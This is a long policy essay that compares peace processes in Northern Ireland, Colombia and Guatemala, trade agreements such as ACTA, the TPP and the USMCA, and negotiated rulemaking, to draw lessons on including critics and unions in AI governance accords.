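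In the comparison, the only lasting peace with a low role for civil society was in Bosnia, where NATO sent more than 60,000 troops to enforce it. Outside force can apparently substitute in part for public support, at great expense. Where civil society had a moderate role and peace lasted, the negotiators were generally democratic or becoming so, and civil society could influence them from outside the talks. Wanis-St. John and Kew conclude that the more representative the negotiators are, the less civil society needs a seat of its own.

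Paffenholz's project on 40 negotiations, the source of the forms of inclusion listed earlier, tried to separate influence from attendance. Negotiators reached and implemented agreements much more often when the additional participants had shaped the terms on the causes of the conflict or how the parties carried them out. Wide participation did not guarantee such influence. Nepal's Constituent Assembly was the most representative in Asia by sex, caste and minority status, but the established parties made the decisions. In Yemen, women held 30 per cent of the seats in a national dialogue, but they rarely voted together and failed to pass many measures that concerned them.

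Paffenholz found only one case in which many participants had significant influence and the talks produced no agreement, although mediators often fear that more participants will make an agreement harder to reach. Avis (2020) does report in *International Actors' Support on Inclusive Peace Processes* that inclusive talks tend to last longer because they need more preparation.

According to the Graduate Institute's *Implications of CCDP Research Project on Participation* (2015), 24 researchers wrote the project's case studies using a common framework, and outside reviewers checked them. But influence is harder to measure than attendance, and researchers who know that a peace process succeeded may be more inclined to see influence in it. Progress in the talks can also be the cause of a group's influence rather than the result. The main parties can more easily listen to a women's group when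 talks are going well, and nobody has influence when talks are collapsing.

*Let the people speak!* (Cuhadar and Druckman, 2024) tested which forms of inclusion help predict durable peace, using a set of 50 peace agreements. Earlier work on the same set had found that procedural justice, or how fairly the negotiators treated each other, was a key predictor. Cuhadar and Druckman added the forms of inclusion to the earlier model step by step, and only inclusive commissions, such as those that monitor an agreement or draft the laws it requires, improved the prediction.

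One suggested reason is that commissions keep civil society involved between the negotiations and the years of implementation. A group that only observed the talks has no role after the signing, when governments start to miss deadlines. But the other forms of inclusion may do more good than this test could detect. Fifty cases are few for comparing so many forms, and if a consultation helps by making the process fairer, the model attributes that benefit to fairness rather than to the consultation.

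### Northern Ireland

More than 3,500 people died in three decades of conflict in Northern Ireland, between mainly Protestant unionists, who wanted to stay in the United Kingdom, and mainly Catholic nationalists, who wanted a united Ireland. In January 1996 an international commission under the former US senator George Mitchell proposed six principles that every party would have to accept before it could take part in talks:

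- to use only democratic and peaceful means;
- to support the total disarmament of paramilitary groups;
- to let an independent commission verify the disarmament;
- to renounce force, or the threat of it, as a way to influence the talks, and to oppose its use by others;
- to abide by any agreement, and to try to change it only by peaceful means;
- to urge an end to "punishment" killings and beatings, and to take steps to prevent them.

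The Mitchell Principles restricted the methods parties could use but not their aims, so Sinn Féin, the political wing of the Irish Republican Army (IRA), could continue to seek a united Ireland. When the talks opened in June 1996, the British and Irish governments kept Sinn Féin out because the IRA had ended its ceasefire. The IRA declared a new ceasefire in July 1997, and Sinn Féin accepted the principles and joined the talks in September. The conditions still applied after a party joined the talks, and the governments briefly suspended Sinn Féin in early 1998 after police blamed the IRA for two killings.

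The Democratic Unionist Party (DUP), a hardline party led by Ian Paisley, walked out of the talks in July 1997 as the governments prepared to admit Sinn Féin. The talks could continue because decisions needed the support of parties that represented a majority of voters in each community, and the unionist parties that stayed still met that test. The talks produced the Good Friday Agreement in April 1998. The DUP campaigned against it, but 71 per cent of voters in Northern Ireland approved it in a referendum. Paffenholz credits a massive civil society campaign with helping to secure that result.

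The agreement shared out ministries according to seats in the new assembly, even to parties that had opposed it. The DUP took its ministries but refused to attend cabinet meetings with Sinn Féin. In 2003 it became the largest unionist party. By then the British government had suspended power-sharing, which did not resume until May 2007, after the IRA had disarmed, Sinn Féin had agreed to support the police, and the British and Irish governments had revised some of the power-sharing rules. Paisley then became first minister alongside Martin McGuinness of Sinn Féin, a former IRA commander.

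The signatories of 1998 therefore made peace without the DUP, but they could not govern for long without it. They also kept the peace after a republican splinter group that had rejected the process killed 29 people with a bomb in Omagh, four months after the agreement. Both events fit Nilsson's finding about outsiders. The DUP's eventual entry depended on its opponents having left open a share of power that it could claim by winning votes. Nilsson's statistics do not record this feature.

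The rating in this case also depends on how researchers classify groups. Wanis-St. John and Kew rate civil society's role as moderate, which by their definition means it had no seat. But activists had founded the Northern Ireland Women's Coalition in 1996 to contest the election that decided which parties could join the talks, and it won a seat. A researcher who counted the coalition as civil society rather than as a party would rate the role as high.

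### Colombia

The Colombian government and the FARC negotiated in Havana from 2012 to 2016. In 2014 they invited 60 victims of the conflict, in five delegations of 12, to testify and make proposals at the negotiating table. In *The Role of Civil Society Actors in Peacemaking*, Brett thinks the visits gradually changed how the negotiators saw the conflict, although they did not have to adopt the victims' proposals.

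The negotiators were less successful with their political opponents. Álvaro Uribe, a popular former president, thought that the agreement let FARC leaders avoid prison and enter politics too easily, and his party had no part in the talks. President Juan Manuel Santos had promised to let voters decide whether to accept the agreement. On 2 October 2016 they rejected it by 50.2 to 49.8 per cent, with a turnout of less than 38 per cent.

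The vote was so close that many things could have decided it, including the heavy rain that kept people at home on the Caribbean coast, where support for the agreement was strong. The result does not prove that giving Uribe a seat at the talks would have saved the agreement, and he might have refused the seat or used it to block the talks. But it does show that including victims, who had a strong moral claim to take part, was not a substitute for including a party with millions of voters.

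Santos then met Uribe and other opponents and took their proposals back to the FARC. The negotiators had a revised text within six weeks. It required the FARC to list its assets and use them to compensate victims. It also set clearer limits on the movements of people serving sentences and removed foreign judges from the special tribunal. FARC leaders could still stand for office, which Uribe had wanted to prevent. Santos sent the new agreement to Congress instead of holding another referendum, and it passed with no votes against because Uribe's party refused to take part.

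The opponents had influenced the text but had not consented to it, and they kept opposing it. Iván Duque, an ally of Uribe, won the presidency in 2018 and tried to change the law on the tribunal, but Congress and the Constitutional Court stopped him. Some FARC commanders took up arms again in 2019, but most former fighters did not. The revised agreement survived a hostile president partly because the court had ruled in 2017 that the next three governments had to carry it out in good faith.

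An earlier attempt had failed for a different reason, which is that inviting people into politics achieves little if it is dangerous for them to accept. Avis recalls that when the government negotiated with the FARC in the 1980s, it offered amnesty but could not protect members who entered politics, and paramilitaries murdered about 3,000 of them.

### Guatemala

On paper, Guatemala is one of the best examples of inclusion. The Civil Society Assembly, the consultative forum mentioned earlier, brought together 82 organisations, and most of its recommendations were included in the accords that ended a 36-year war in 1996. Brett credits the Assembly with a decisive part in the accord on indigenous rights. The government and the guerrillas have not gone back to war, so the country counts as a success in studies that measure peace by battle deaths.

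Some of the country's most powerful people were outside the assembly. Paffenholz reports that the landowners' association was excluded and later lobbied, with the political establishment, against carrying out the accords. CACIF, the main business federation, took no part in the assembly either. These groups could obstruct the peace without weapons because they had money and access to politicians.

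The assembly also limited its own demands. Unequal ownership of land had been a main cause of the war, but the economic elite refused to consider redistribution. According to Brett, most member organisations decided not to press for it because they feared losing what they had won in other accords. One peasant organisation, CONIC, kept demanding redistribution and stepped up its land occupations, and the rest publicly disowned it. The final accords offered poor farmers loans to buy land, but the plots were often infertile and overpriced. Many farmers abandoned the land and were left with the debt.

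Several of the reforms, including recognition of the country's indigenous peoples and a narrower role for the army, required changes to the constitution. The accords had called for about a dozen amendments, but Congress expanded the package to about 50. Voters rejected all of them in May 1999. Turnout was under 20%, compared with about 80% in the Northern Irish referendum.

Brett's account suggests why the assembly's success did not carry over to the vote. Its members represented a limited section of the population, and many Guatemalans preferred not to discuss the war. Once the negotiators had signed, Congress and the parties took charge again, and the organisations that had influenced the accords lost much of their leverage. The United States Institute of Peace's *From the Street to the Peace Table* (2021) similarly concludes from Guatemala and five other peace processes that even movements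 with a direct part in negotiations cannot be sure that anyone will carry out the agreement.

None of this proves that the assembly was a mistake. Brett is critical of the outcome but still thinks the accords would have been narrower if armed groups had negotiated alone. He recommends making civil society proposals binding, although in Guatemala that might have driven the government or the army away from the talks.

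### Whether easier conflicts allow more inclusion

The statistics may partly reflect the kinds of conflict in which mediators are able to include more groups. Two sides that are tired of fighting and trust each other a little may be willing to admit churches and unions, and peace may last because the two sides are tired of fighting rather than because those groups were included.

An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that agreements in easy conflicts have a 2 per cent risk of breaking down each year and those in hard conflicts a 12 per cent risk, regardless of who takes part. If 80 per cent of the inclusive agreements come from easy conflicts, their average risk is 4 per cent. If only 20 per cent of the other agreements do, their average risk is 10 per cent. The inclusive agreements then appear 60 per cent less likely to break down, almost the same as Nilsson's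 result, even though inclusion did not reduce the risk.

Nilsson's adjustments for the length and intensity of the war and for economic development should remove some of this bias, but they cannot remove all of it, because nobody has a good measure of how much the leaders on each side wanted peace. Her study of rebel groups has a related limitation because it covers only conflicts in which someone signed an agreement. It leaves out conflicts where the outsiders were so dangerous that no agreement seemed worth signing. The signatories she studied may have coped well with outsiders because those who expected to cope badly never signed.

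The bias could also make the statistics understate the benefit of inclusion. Paffenholz found that mediators and warring parties usually widened participation for practical reasons, such as winning public support or bringing in hardliners. If they do this mainly when an agreement looks weak, inclusive agreements are more likely to fail from the start.

*Pushing the doors open* (Nilsson and Svensson, 2023) examines how unarmed groups come to be included in peace efforts, using monthly data on civil wars in Africa and the Americas from 1989 to 2018. Protests by civil society made inclusion more likely, but attempts to build trust through dialogue had no such effect. This complicates the results on durability, because a movement that can organise large protests may hold leaders to an agreement whether or not it was included. Abbs and Petrova (2021) report that settlements of civil wars were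 three times more likely where there had been nonviolent campaigns, which also suggests that a movement's strength matters apart from its inclusion.

The age of the evidence is another reason for caution. The agreements Nilsson studied date from 1989 to 2004. *Where have all the peace agreements gone?* (Svensson, 2026) finds that mediation has since become less effective and that warring parties now reach fewer agreements. What worked in the years after the Cold War may work less well today, even in civil wars.

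### How far the comparison with AI holds

Few critics of AI have weapons or could wage anything like a war, so the most obvious argument for including rebel groups in a peace agreement, that they may otherwise keep fighting, does not apply to most of them. The 84 per cent increase in overall violence came from rebel groups that already had soldiers and kept using them. A safety campaign or a translators' union left out of an AI accord has no comparable way to keep fighting, so the figure cannot be used to predict how such a group will respond. The 64 per cent reduction cannot be applied to AI either, because it measures whether former enemies start killing each other again.

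The parties to an AI agreement also have different reasons to break it than the parties to a peace agreement. Two armies that return to war both suffer, but a developer that skips a safety test may gain customers while the harm falls on other people. Peace researchers can reasonably measure success by whether an agreement survives, since even a disappointing peace usually means fewer deaths. But an AI agreement can survive because it requires so little that nobody minds keeping it, and a voluntary accord that lasts for 20 years without changing what any company does would be a failure.

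Nilsson's explanation for the signatories' behaviour applies better to AI accords. Governments and companies that sign one know that some movements reject it, and they can take the expected protests and lawsuits into account. They can make a useful agreement without waiting for everyone's consent. But the explanation covers only opposition that the signatories foresaw, and Santos misjudged the vote even though he knew that Uribe opposed him.

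The peace agreements in Colombia and Guatemala are a closer parallel to AI policy than armed conflict is, because the opponents who damaged them used votes, money and lobbying. An AI treaty that needs approval from a legislature or the public could fail in the same way, even if many sympathetic organisations backed it. Guatemala's landowners also resemble a wealthy industry more than a protest movement.

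The evidence on civil society is relevant to AI critics because it concerns unarmed groups, but it comes mostly from countries with weak democracies or none. Nilsson found that including civil society had a particularly strong effect on overall peace in undemocratic societies. Wanis-St. John and Kew would expect a separate seat for civil society to matter less when elected representatives negotiate. This is a reason not to assume a large benefit in the United States or Europe. It is a weaker reason when company executives do much of the drafting, as they did for the White House Accord, because voters cannot remove executives.

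Countries where peaceful campaigns led to a change of government may be a closer comparison. *Nonviolent Action and Transitions to Democracy* (Dudouet) combines statistical analysis of such transitions with case studies of Egypt, Tunisia and Ukraine. It concludes that including grassroots groups in talks is unlikely to resolve their grievances without proper selection of participants, rules of procedure and a balance of power. These groups had at least shown that they could force a government to respond, which most AI campaigns have not.

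The result on commissions suggests that unions, independent evaluators and other critics could sit on a permanent body that checks whether companies keep their promises after an AI agreement, even if they had no part in writing it. The White House Accord has no such body. Cuhadar and Druckman's finding does not show that one would work for AI, but the reason they suggest for the finding applies here, because much of what the accord requires is still to be decided while the companies carry it out.

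The Mitchell Principles can also be adapted. A government could ask everyone who joins talks on AI, including companies, to renounce violence, threats and sabotage, and to use only lawful means to change the result. Most critics already meet that condition. Requiring participants to accept the continued development of frontier AI would be a mistake, because it would turn a rule about methods into one about aims and exclude hostile movements from the start. Any promise to abide by the outcome should also be worded carefully, because a campaign that sits on an advisory panel should remain free to oppose the panel's recommendations in court or at an election.

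Such conditions matter because the choice of whom to invite affects how groups behave. Paffenholz, Hirblinger and colleagues (2017) warn in *Preventing Violence through Inclusion* that admitting only groups with enough military power can make rebellion more attractive and encourage others to escalate. A government that ignored peaceful critics of AI until someone attacked a data centre, and then opened talks, would create the same incentive for violence.

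## What trade agreements show about secrecy and opposition

Trade talks resemble AI talks more closely than peace talks do. Governments hold trade talks in confidence and usually give companies better access than anyone else. Unions, campaigners and opposition parties may see the full text only after the negotiators have finished, and then try to get legislators to reject it. Between 2012 and 2020, opponents defeated one agreement in Europe, saw the United States abandon another, and got parts of a third rewritten before it passed easily.

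### The Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement

The European Union and its member states negotiated the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA) with ten other countries, including the United States and Japan. Supporters said it would harmonise protection for people who produce music, films, medicines and fashion goods (Melvin, 2012, *EU Parliament rejects ACTA anti-piracy treaty*). Formal talks began in 2008, and for nearly two years the governments published no draft, so internet freedom campaigners had to rely on leaks. In March 2010 the European Parliament, which had no seat at the talks, voted 663 to 13 to demand more openness. The negotiators released a draft the next month.

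The EU and 22 of its members signed the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA) in January 2012 (The Next Web, *The European Parliament rejects ACTA, with a 478 to 39 majority*, 2012). Large street protests began in Poland and spread across Europe. The European Parliament received a petition with 2.8 million signatures from around the world, and thousands of citizens phoned or emailed its members (European Parliament, 2012). Five parliamentary committees gave negative opinions (Jasserand, *European Parliament*, 2012). On 4 July the Parliament rejected ACTA by 478 votes to 39, with 165 abstentions. This was the first time it had used its power under the Lisbon Treaty to reject an international trade agreement. The vote kept every EU country out. ACTA needed six ratifications to take effect, and only Japan ever ratified it.

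Some of those who abstained objected to the timing. Conservative members had wanted to wait until the EU's Court of Justice ruled on whether ACTA was lawful, but they lost the vote to delay. ACTA would still have failed by 478 to 204 if everyone who abstained had supported it.

Secrecy is only part of the explanation, because the final text of ACTA had been public for more than a year when the protests began. But the early secrecy may have done lasting damage. Leaked papers had suggested that internet providers might have to cut off customers who repeatedly copied files illegally. The final text contained no such requirement, but people who had learned about ACTA from leaks had little reason to believe official reassurances.

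Opponents also disliked what remained in the text. David Martin, the member who guided ACTA through the Parliament, thought it so vague that it could endanger citizens' liberties. *ACTA vote in European Parliament* (2012), by BEUC, Europe's main consumer organisation, objects that internet providers should not enforce copyright. More openness would not have answered either complaint unless the negotiators had also changed the text. The timing also helped opponents, because Wikipedia and other websites had blacked out their pages days before the EU signed, in protest against two American copyright bills, and many internet users therefore already knew the issue.

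### Cleared advisers in the United States

American unions have had a formal advisory role in trade policy since the Trade Act of 1974. Section 135 of the act requires the president to seek advice from business, labour and other groups before entering a trade agreement. Officials need not follow the advice, but they must tell the advisers about any significant departure from it. Advisers may attend international meetings if the head of the American delegation agrees, but they cannot negotiate.

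*Other-Than-Industry Representation on Industry Trade Advisory Committees* (Simmons, 2014) describes the three tiers of committees on which the advisers sit. The top committee considers trade policy as a whole and has up to 45 members, who must include labour, environmental and consumer representatives. The second tier covers broad subjects and includes the Labor Advisory Committee, which has up to 30 members from the unions. The third tier gives technical advice, and in 2014 it had 16 committees for industry and six for agriculture.

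Members are called "cleared advisers" because they have security clearances and may see confidential material but not disclose it. Officials can close a committee's meetings if openness would seriously compromise the government's bargaining position. Accounts differ on how much the advisers see. Simmons says that they are the only people outside government with access to draft texts, while *Secrets and Influence*, an article from New Zealand, says that they do not receive the negotiating text. Both seem partly right, because the union advisers described below could read what the United States had proposed, but seldom the current draft, which included other countries' proposals.

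When negotiations end, each committee whose field the agreement affects must report to the president, Congress and the US Trade Representative, the official in charge of trade talks. The reports are due within 30 days after the president notifies Congress that he intends to enter the agreement. The Labor Advisory Committee must give its opinion on whether the agreement serves the country's economic interests and achieves the objectives Congress set. Legislators can use the report to decide how to vote, but it comes too late to change the text unless Congress sends the negotiators back.

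Critics say the system favours industry. The American Economic Liberties Project's *Business Interests Dominate U.S. Trade Advisory System* (2023) counted more than 400 advisers from business, or 84 per cent of the total. The project campaigns against corporate power, but official auditors found much the same imbalance in 2002. According to Simmons, they reported that most non-business members sat on a few second-tier committees, which were less active and productive than those in the third tier. Members of the industry committees must normally represent an organisation that trades internationally, which excludes most unions and environmental groups.

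Defenders reply that the industry committees exist to give technical advice from industry, and that companies would speak less freely if they feared leaks. They also argue that other groups have places elsewhere in the system. A federal court rejected this argument in 1999 and ordered officials to try to add an environmental representative to each of two committees on forest products, partly because the members received information that outsiders could not get. But in 2008 an appeals court held that the law set no usable standard for a "fairly balanced" committee and left the matter to Congress and the president.

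Separate committees can also keep advisers from answering each other. In 2009 environmental advisers learned that some industry advisers had urged the government to challenge an EU chemicals regulation at the World Trade Organization. Several environmental groups supported the regulation, and the head of one alleged that officials at first resisted giving the environmental committee a copy of the recommendation, which delayed its reply.

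### The Trans-Pacific Partnership

The Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP) was a trade agreement among 12 countries, including the United States, Japan, Mexico and Vietnam. American union leaders served as cleared advisers, but they complained that officials kept the most important drafts from them. In May 2015, members of the Labor Advisory Committee (2015) wrote that they had last received a comprehensive proposal for the labour chapter in December 2011. Officials sometimes read them extracts without showing them the text.

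Members of Congress had limited access too. GBH's *A Trade Deal Read in Secret by Only a Few* (2015) reported that senators could read the draft in a soundproof room in the Capitol basement. They had to hand over their phones and leave their notes behind, and could not ask outside lawyers or industry experts to analyse the text.

In April 2015 the union advisers gave officials a 16-page report to help legislators understand the draft. They wanted Congress to read it before voting on "fast track", a procedure that lets Congress approve or reject a trade agreement but not amend it. Three weeks later the Department of Labor replied that it could not accept the report as a committee document because the committee had not discussed it at a meeting. Under the Trade Act, officials call the committee's meetings, so the members could not call one themselves.

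Officials eventually let the members publish five pages, with a passage removed, provided they did not present them as the committee's work. The other 11 pages reproduced a letter the committee had discussed at a 2014 meeting. Officials had not reviewed these pages, so Richard Trumka, president of the union federation AFL-CIO, blacked them out. By then the Senate had voted for fast track.

The duty of secrecy also weakened the advisers in public debate. President Barack Obama complained that critics attacked an agreement from 25 years earlier instead of telling him what was wrong with this one. Michael Wessel, who advised the Labor Advisory Committee on behalf of the steelworkers' union, replied in an article excerpted in Common Dreams' *I've Read Obama's Secret Trade Deal* (2015). He had read the text that officials gave advisers and had specific objections, but the law forbade him to publish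 them, which he called a "perfect Catch 22". He had to be vague in public, a restriction that didn't apply to campaigners who had never seen the draft.

The governments published the full text of the TPP in November 2015, and the unions still opposed the agreement. The Labor Advisory Committee (2015) told Obama in its final report that the TPP would probably cost jobs and lower wages. It objected that the agreement had no enforceable rule against countries holding down their currencies to make exports cheaper, and that it let foreign investors challenge laws before private tribunals. It also said that officials had never properly consulted it about separate agreements on labour law with Vietnam, Malaysia and Brunei. Earlier access would therefore have satisfied the unions only if it had let them change the terms. The Advisory Committee for Trade Policy and Negotiations (2015), the more business-minded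 top committee, reported one day later that a majority of its members endorsed the TPP.

The 12 governments signed the TPP in February 2016, but Congress never voted on it. Trump had campaigned against it and withdrew the United States in January 2017, three days after taking office. His opponent, Hillary Clinton, had also come out against it, which suggests that the unions had some influence on the Democrats. But the unions did not elect Trump, and many voters in former manufacturing regions distrusted trade agreements whatever their leaders advised.

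Some senior Republicans objected instead that the TPP protected makers of biologic drugs (medicines produced from living organisms) from competitors for too short a period. The Labor Advisory Committee thought the agreement already protected drug companies too much. Including both groups earlier would have exposed this conflict but might not have resolved it. The other 11 countries went ahead in 2018 with a version that suspended several terms the American negotiators had wanted.

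### The agreement that replaced NAFTA

In November 2018 the United States, Mexico and Canada signed an agreement (USMCA) to replace the 1994 North American Free Trade Agreement. The unions had not yet decided whether to support it. The Labor Advisory Committee (2018) reserved judgment in October. A month later the AFL-CIO's trade specialist, Celeste Drake, told a federal trade agency that without better enforcement the labour provisions would be weaker than those in the Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP) (Icso, 2018, *AFL-CIO tells ITC that USMCA's labor provisions are 'weaker' than TPP's*).

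Democrats took control of the House of Representatives in January 2019. According to *The Revised USMCA* (2019), they refused to advance the legislation needed for the agreement until the governments renegotiated several provisions. House Democrats agreed on changes with the US Trade Representative, Robert Lighthizer, who then negotiated them with Mexico and Canada. The three countries signed the amendments on 10 December 2019. The table lists the main amendments, based on the Congressional Research Service's *USMCA* (2020).

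| Subject | Text signed in 2018 | Amended text |
|---|---|---|
| Disputes between governments | A government could block a dispute panel by refusing to help choose its members | The panel goes ahead anyway |
| Workers' rights | The complaining government had to prove that a violation affected trade or investment | The panel presumes that it did unless the accused government shows otherwise |
| Individual workplaces | No special procedure | An independent panel can investigate a workplace suspected of denying union rights, and its goods can lose their low tariffs |
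| Environment | Named three environmental treaties; the complaining government had to prove an effect on trade or investment | Names seven treaties; the panel presumes an effect |
| Biologic drugs | Competitors could not rely on the original maker's trial data for 10 years | No minimum period |
| Cars | 70 per cent of the steel had to come from North America | From the seventh year, producers must also melt and pour that steel there |

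These changes won the AFL-CIO's support, which made it easier for House Democrats to back the agreement, according to the Pacific Council's *USMCA Trade Deal On Track to Take Effect in the Near Future*. The House passed the legislation by 385 votes to 41 and the Senate by 89 to 10. White & Case's *Congress Approves Legislation to Implement US-Mexico-Canada Agreement* (2020) notes that the House margin was the widest for any recent American trade agreement.

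The concessions fell mostly on people outside the bargain between Lighthizer and the Democrats. American drug companies lost a term that would have made Canada and Mexico lengthen their protection for biologics, which was eight years in Canada and five in Mexico. The 12-year period in American law did not change. Mexico accepted closer supervision of its factories. The workplace procedure applies to American sites only if they have already broken American law, so it mainly affects Mexico. According to BSS, the Mexican government resisted factory inspections, and independent labour experts were reportedly the compromise. *The Scorecard of the USMCA Protocol of Amendment* (2019) also found considerable unease in Mexico about the American labour officials who would monitor the reforms from the embassy and consulates. Canada gave up less because it shared many of the House Democrats' aims. The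 main drawbacks for the Trump administration were a year's delay and having to share credit with its opponents.

Several groups remained opposed. The International Association of Machinists thought that the amended agreement would still let companies move jobs to Mexico. The Sierra Club and the League of Conservation Voters objected that it did nothing about climate change. Some unions that welcomed the changes also had doubts. People's World's *USMCA* quotes Rory Gamble, president of the car workers' union, who praised the stronger labour chapter but warned that Mexico would find its reforms hard to carry out. The Democrats could pass the agreement without satisfying every critic because the AFL-CIO's support gave enough Democrats in Congress a reason to vote for it.

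Electoral politics also helps explain the large majorities. Many House Democrats represented districts that Trump had won and wanted a practical achievement to show voters. The House impeached Trump on 18 December and approved his trade agreement the next day. Trump had also threatened to withdraw from NAFTA, so legislators who rejected its replacement risked ending up with neither. Mexico's economy was barely growing and depended on trade with the United States, as PBS's *These 4 changes helped Trump and Democrats agree to the USMCA* pointed out, so it was hard for the Mexican government to refuse the amendments.

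The contrast with the TPP is nevertheless informative, because the same advisory committee took part in both negotiations under the same law. Obama won the House vote on fast track in 2015 with Republican support and only 28 Democrats, so he could proceed without the unions' approval. In 2019 Trump needed a House that the unions' allies controlled. Wessel, still a cleared adviser, testified to the Senate on behalf of organised labour that year, but the unions' leverage came from the House Democrats' ability to withhold a vote. (Putnam's account of ratification would predict this.)

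Openness explains less of why the USMCA passed and the TPP failed in the United States. The administration sent the USMCA bill to Congress on 13 December 2019, and the House passed it six days later. The public, by contrast, had more than a year to read the TPP before the United States withdrew. Confidential talks can therefore produce a lasting agreement if the people with the power to block it take part, or trust someone who does.

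### What cleared advisers could offer in AI talks

AI negotiators have some better reasons for secrecy than trade negotiators. A government usually hides its position on tariffs to get better terms, and a leak mostly weakens its bargaining position. Publishing the details of a test in which a model helped design a pathogen might help someone make one. Developers also have trade secrets, such as training methods, that a rival could copy.

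Most terms of an AI agreement contain neither dangerous information nor trade secrets. Unions and safety critics can discuss who appoints an auditor, how soon a company must report an incident and what penalty it pays without knowing how any model works. A negotiator who cites biological weapons as a reason to withhold those clauses is using the need to protect dangerous information to hide terms that contain none.

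American trade law already separates some of these kinds of information. Trade secrets that companies submit in confidence can go to designated officials and members of Congress with their staff. The law does not list advisory committees among the recipients of these secrets, but the committees can receive other confidential material. An AI agreement could follow the same division. A union adviser might read the current draft of a rule on layoffs without seeing a developer's code, while a few independent evaluators with stricter clearances examined the results of dangerous tests. The evaluators could then report that a safety threshold was too lax without publishing the test.

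Experience with the TPP suggests several changes to the American model. Advisers would need the current draft, including other parties' proposals, early enough to influence it. They should be able to call their own meetings, as the top trade committee already can if two thirds of its members agree. Union and safety advisers should see what companies have recommended, so that they can answer it. Advisers would also need a right to publish their objections before anyone signs, and someone other than the negotiators should decide within a few days which sentences to remove. Without that deadline, officials could delay a critical report until after the vote, as happened with fast track.

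Even an improved system could co-opt critics. USTR's *Advisory Committees* describes the trade committees as a way to hear from stakeholders and to "build support" for the government's policy. A safety critic who accepts a clearance may find, as Wessel did, that the rules forbid mentioning the best evidence for an objection. Officials would also decide who received a clearance, so an administration that distrusted safety evaluators could reject them on security grounds. A campaign can reduce these risks by letting one member accept a clearance while the others remain free to speak, though the cleared member could not tell them whether their public criticisms were still accurate.

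## What negotiated regulation and environmental commissions show

In negotiated rulemaking, an American agency drafts a regulation together with the companies, campaign groups and other parties that might otherwise sue over it. The aim, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Negotiated Rulemaking*, is a draft that all of them can accept. Union advisers on American trade agreements have a smaller role, since they can only comment on a text that officials negotiate. The lawyer Philip Harter recommended negotiated rulemaking in a 1982 report, and Congress endorsed it in the Negotiated Rulemaking Act of 1990.

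*Assessing Consensus* (Coglianese, 1997) sets out the steps of negotiated regulation. The head of the agency first decides whether the subject is suitable. The rule should affect only a limited number of interests, and their representatives should be likely to bargain in good faith and agree within a fixed time. The agency then publishes a list of proposed members, and anyone it has overlooked has 30 days to apply for a seat. The committee normally has no more than 25 members, including agency staff, and meets in public. Its decisions must be unanimous unless the members unanimously choose a looser standard. If they agree on a text, the agency usually publishes it as its own proposal and takes public comments before making the rule final.

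Unanimity gives each member a veto over the committee's draft but not the regulation, because the agency can write the rule alone if the talks fail. Harter wanted the agency's negotiator to tell the other members what the agency would probably do in that case, which *In Memory of Phil Harter* (2023) calls the "default option". A company that expects a strict rule from the agency has a reason to settle.

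### Time and lawsuits

Supporters of negotiated regulation promised faster rules and fewer lawsuits. They told Congress that opponents challenged 80 per cent of the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) rules in court. Coglianese traced this figure to speeches by a former head of the agency and found no analysis to support it. His own count from court records was 26 per cent for 1987 to 1991, and 35 per cent for significant rules under two major environmental laws.

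Coglianese then looked for every negotiated rulemaking in the federal government up to the end of 1996. Agencies had announced 67 and completed 35, less than 0.1 per cent of all the rules they issued. The EPA had completed 12, more than any other agency, so he compared those 12 with its ordinary rules.

The 12 negotiated rules took an average of 1,013 days from the announcement of the talks to the final rule. An earlier study of 150 of the EPA's more substantial rules found an average of 1,108 days. This small advantage may not be real, because Coglianese's count excludes the preparation before the announcement, which could take months. Opponents challenged six of the 12 rules in court.

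With only 12 rules, the count does not show that negotiation provokes lawsuits. If each rule had a 35 per cent chance of a lawsuit, opponents would challenge six or more of them about one time in five. But the count is hard to reconcile with the claim in a 1993 government review that negotiation had cut the lawsuit rate to 20 per cent. At that rate, six or more challenges would happen only about one time in fifty.

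The groups that challenged negotiated rules in court included both committee members and outsiders. The American Petroleum Institute helped to negotiate a rule on cleaner petrol and then sued over part of it. The same rule made haulage companies liable if the fuel they carried fell below the standard, and their trade association, which had no seat on the committee, also sued.

A rule on wood furniture coatings shows how members of a negotiating committee can agree to terms that harm groups outside it. Environmental groups feared that furniture makers would switch to other harmful chemicals, so the committee agreed on a list of substances "of potential concern". The furniture industry did not use these substances, so it gave up little by accepting the list. Three chemical trade associations that were not on the committee went to court over the list.

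A lawsuit does not always mean that the talks failed. Judges decided only two of the six cases, and they upheld one rule completely and most of the other. Most of the other cases led to further bargaining with the agency. But Coglianese argued that negotiation creates disputes of its own, over who gets a seat, what the agreement means and whether the agency has kept to it.

### Harter's reply

According to Freeman and Langbein (2000), in *Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy Benefit*, Harter objected that Coglianese had used the wrong start and end dates for some negotiations and had counted an abandoned one as completed. With these corrections, Harter estimated that negotiation saved about 32 per cent of the time. He also said that none of the rules challenged in court had matched what the participants agreed, so the agreements could not have caused the lawsuits.

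The disagreement about time depends heavily on two slow rules. A standard to protect farmworkers from pesticides took 2,528 days, and one party left the talks. A rule on leaks from chemical equipment took 1,823 days, partly because Congress changed the law and the EPA merged the rule into a larger one. Excluding the farmworker standard lowers the average of Coglianese's figures from 1,013 to 876 days. Excluding both rules lowers it to 781 days, about 30 per cent below the average for ordinary rules.

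Coglianese's average is the better guide for an official deciding whether to open talks, because it includes talks that failed and the official does not know who will walk out. Leaving out the failures makes sense if the question is how long successful talks take. Congress can also delay ordinary rules by changing the law.

Harter's argument about lawsuits has some force, since parties have less reason to sue if the agency enacts their compromise unchanged. But it does not explain the furniture case, in which outsiders objected to something the committee had agreed on. In *Assessing the Advocacy of Negotiated Rulemaking*, Coglianese (2001) maintained that none of the criticisms undermined his results, and that Harter had no credible evidence for his further claim that negotiated rules were better than ordinary ones.

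### What the participants thought

Neil Kerwin and Laura Langbein interviewed more than 100 people who had taken part in eight of the EPA's negotiations. Participants gave an average overall rating of 2.1 on a scale from −5 to +5. When asked what they liked, they most often mentioned something they had learned, and they had learned far more from each other than from the agency.

Kerwin and Langbein then put the same questions to participants in six ordinary rulemakings, chosen to match the negotiated ones in subject, complexity and degree of conflict. The negotiators were more satisfied, even after allowing for how much each thought the rule benefited their own organisation. Freeman and Langbein call this a "legitimacy benefit", though it is legitimacy only in the sociological sense, as perceived by the participants. The difference also depends on the question. In an early draft of the comparison,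 85 per cent of negotiators said the benefits of taking part at least matched the costs, against 76 per cent of participants in ordinary rulemaking, a difference that was not statistically significant.

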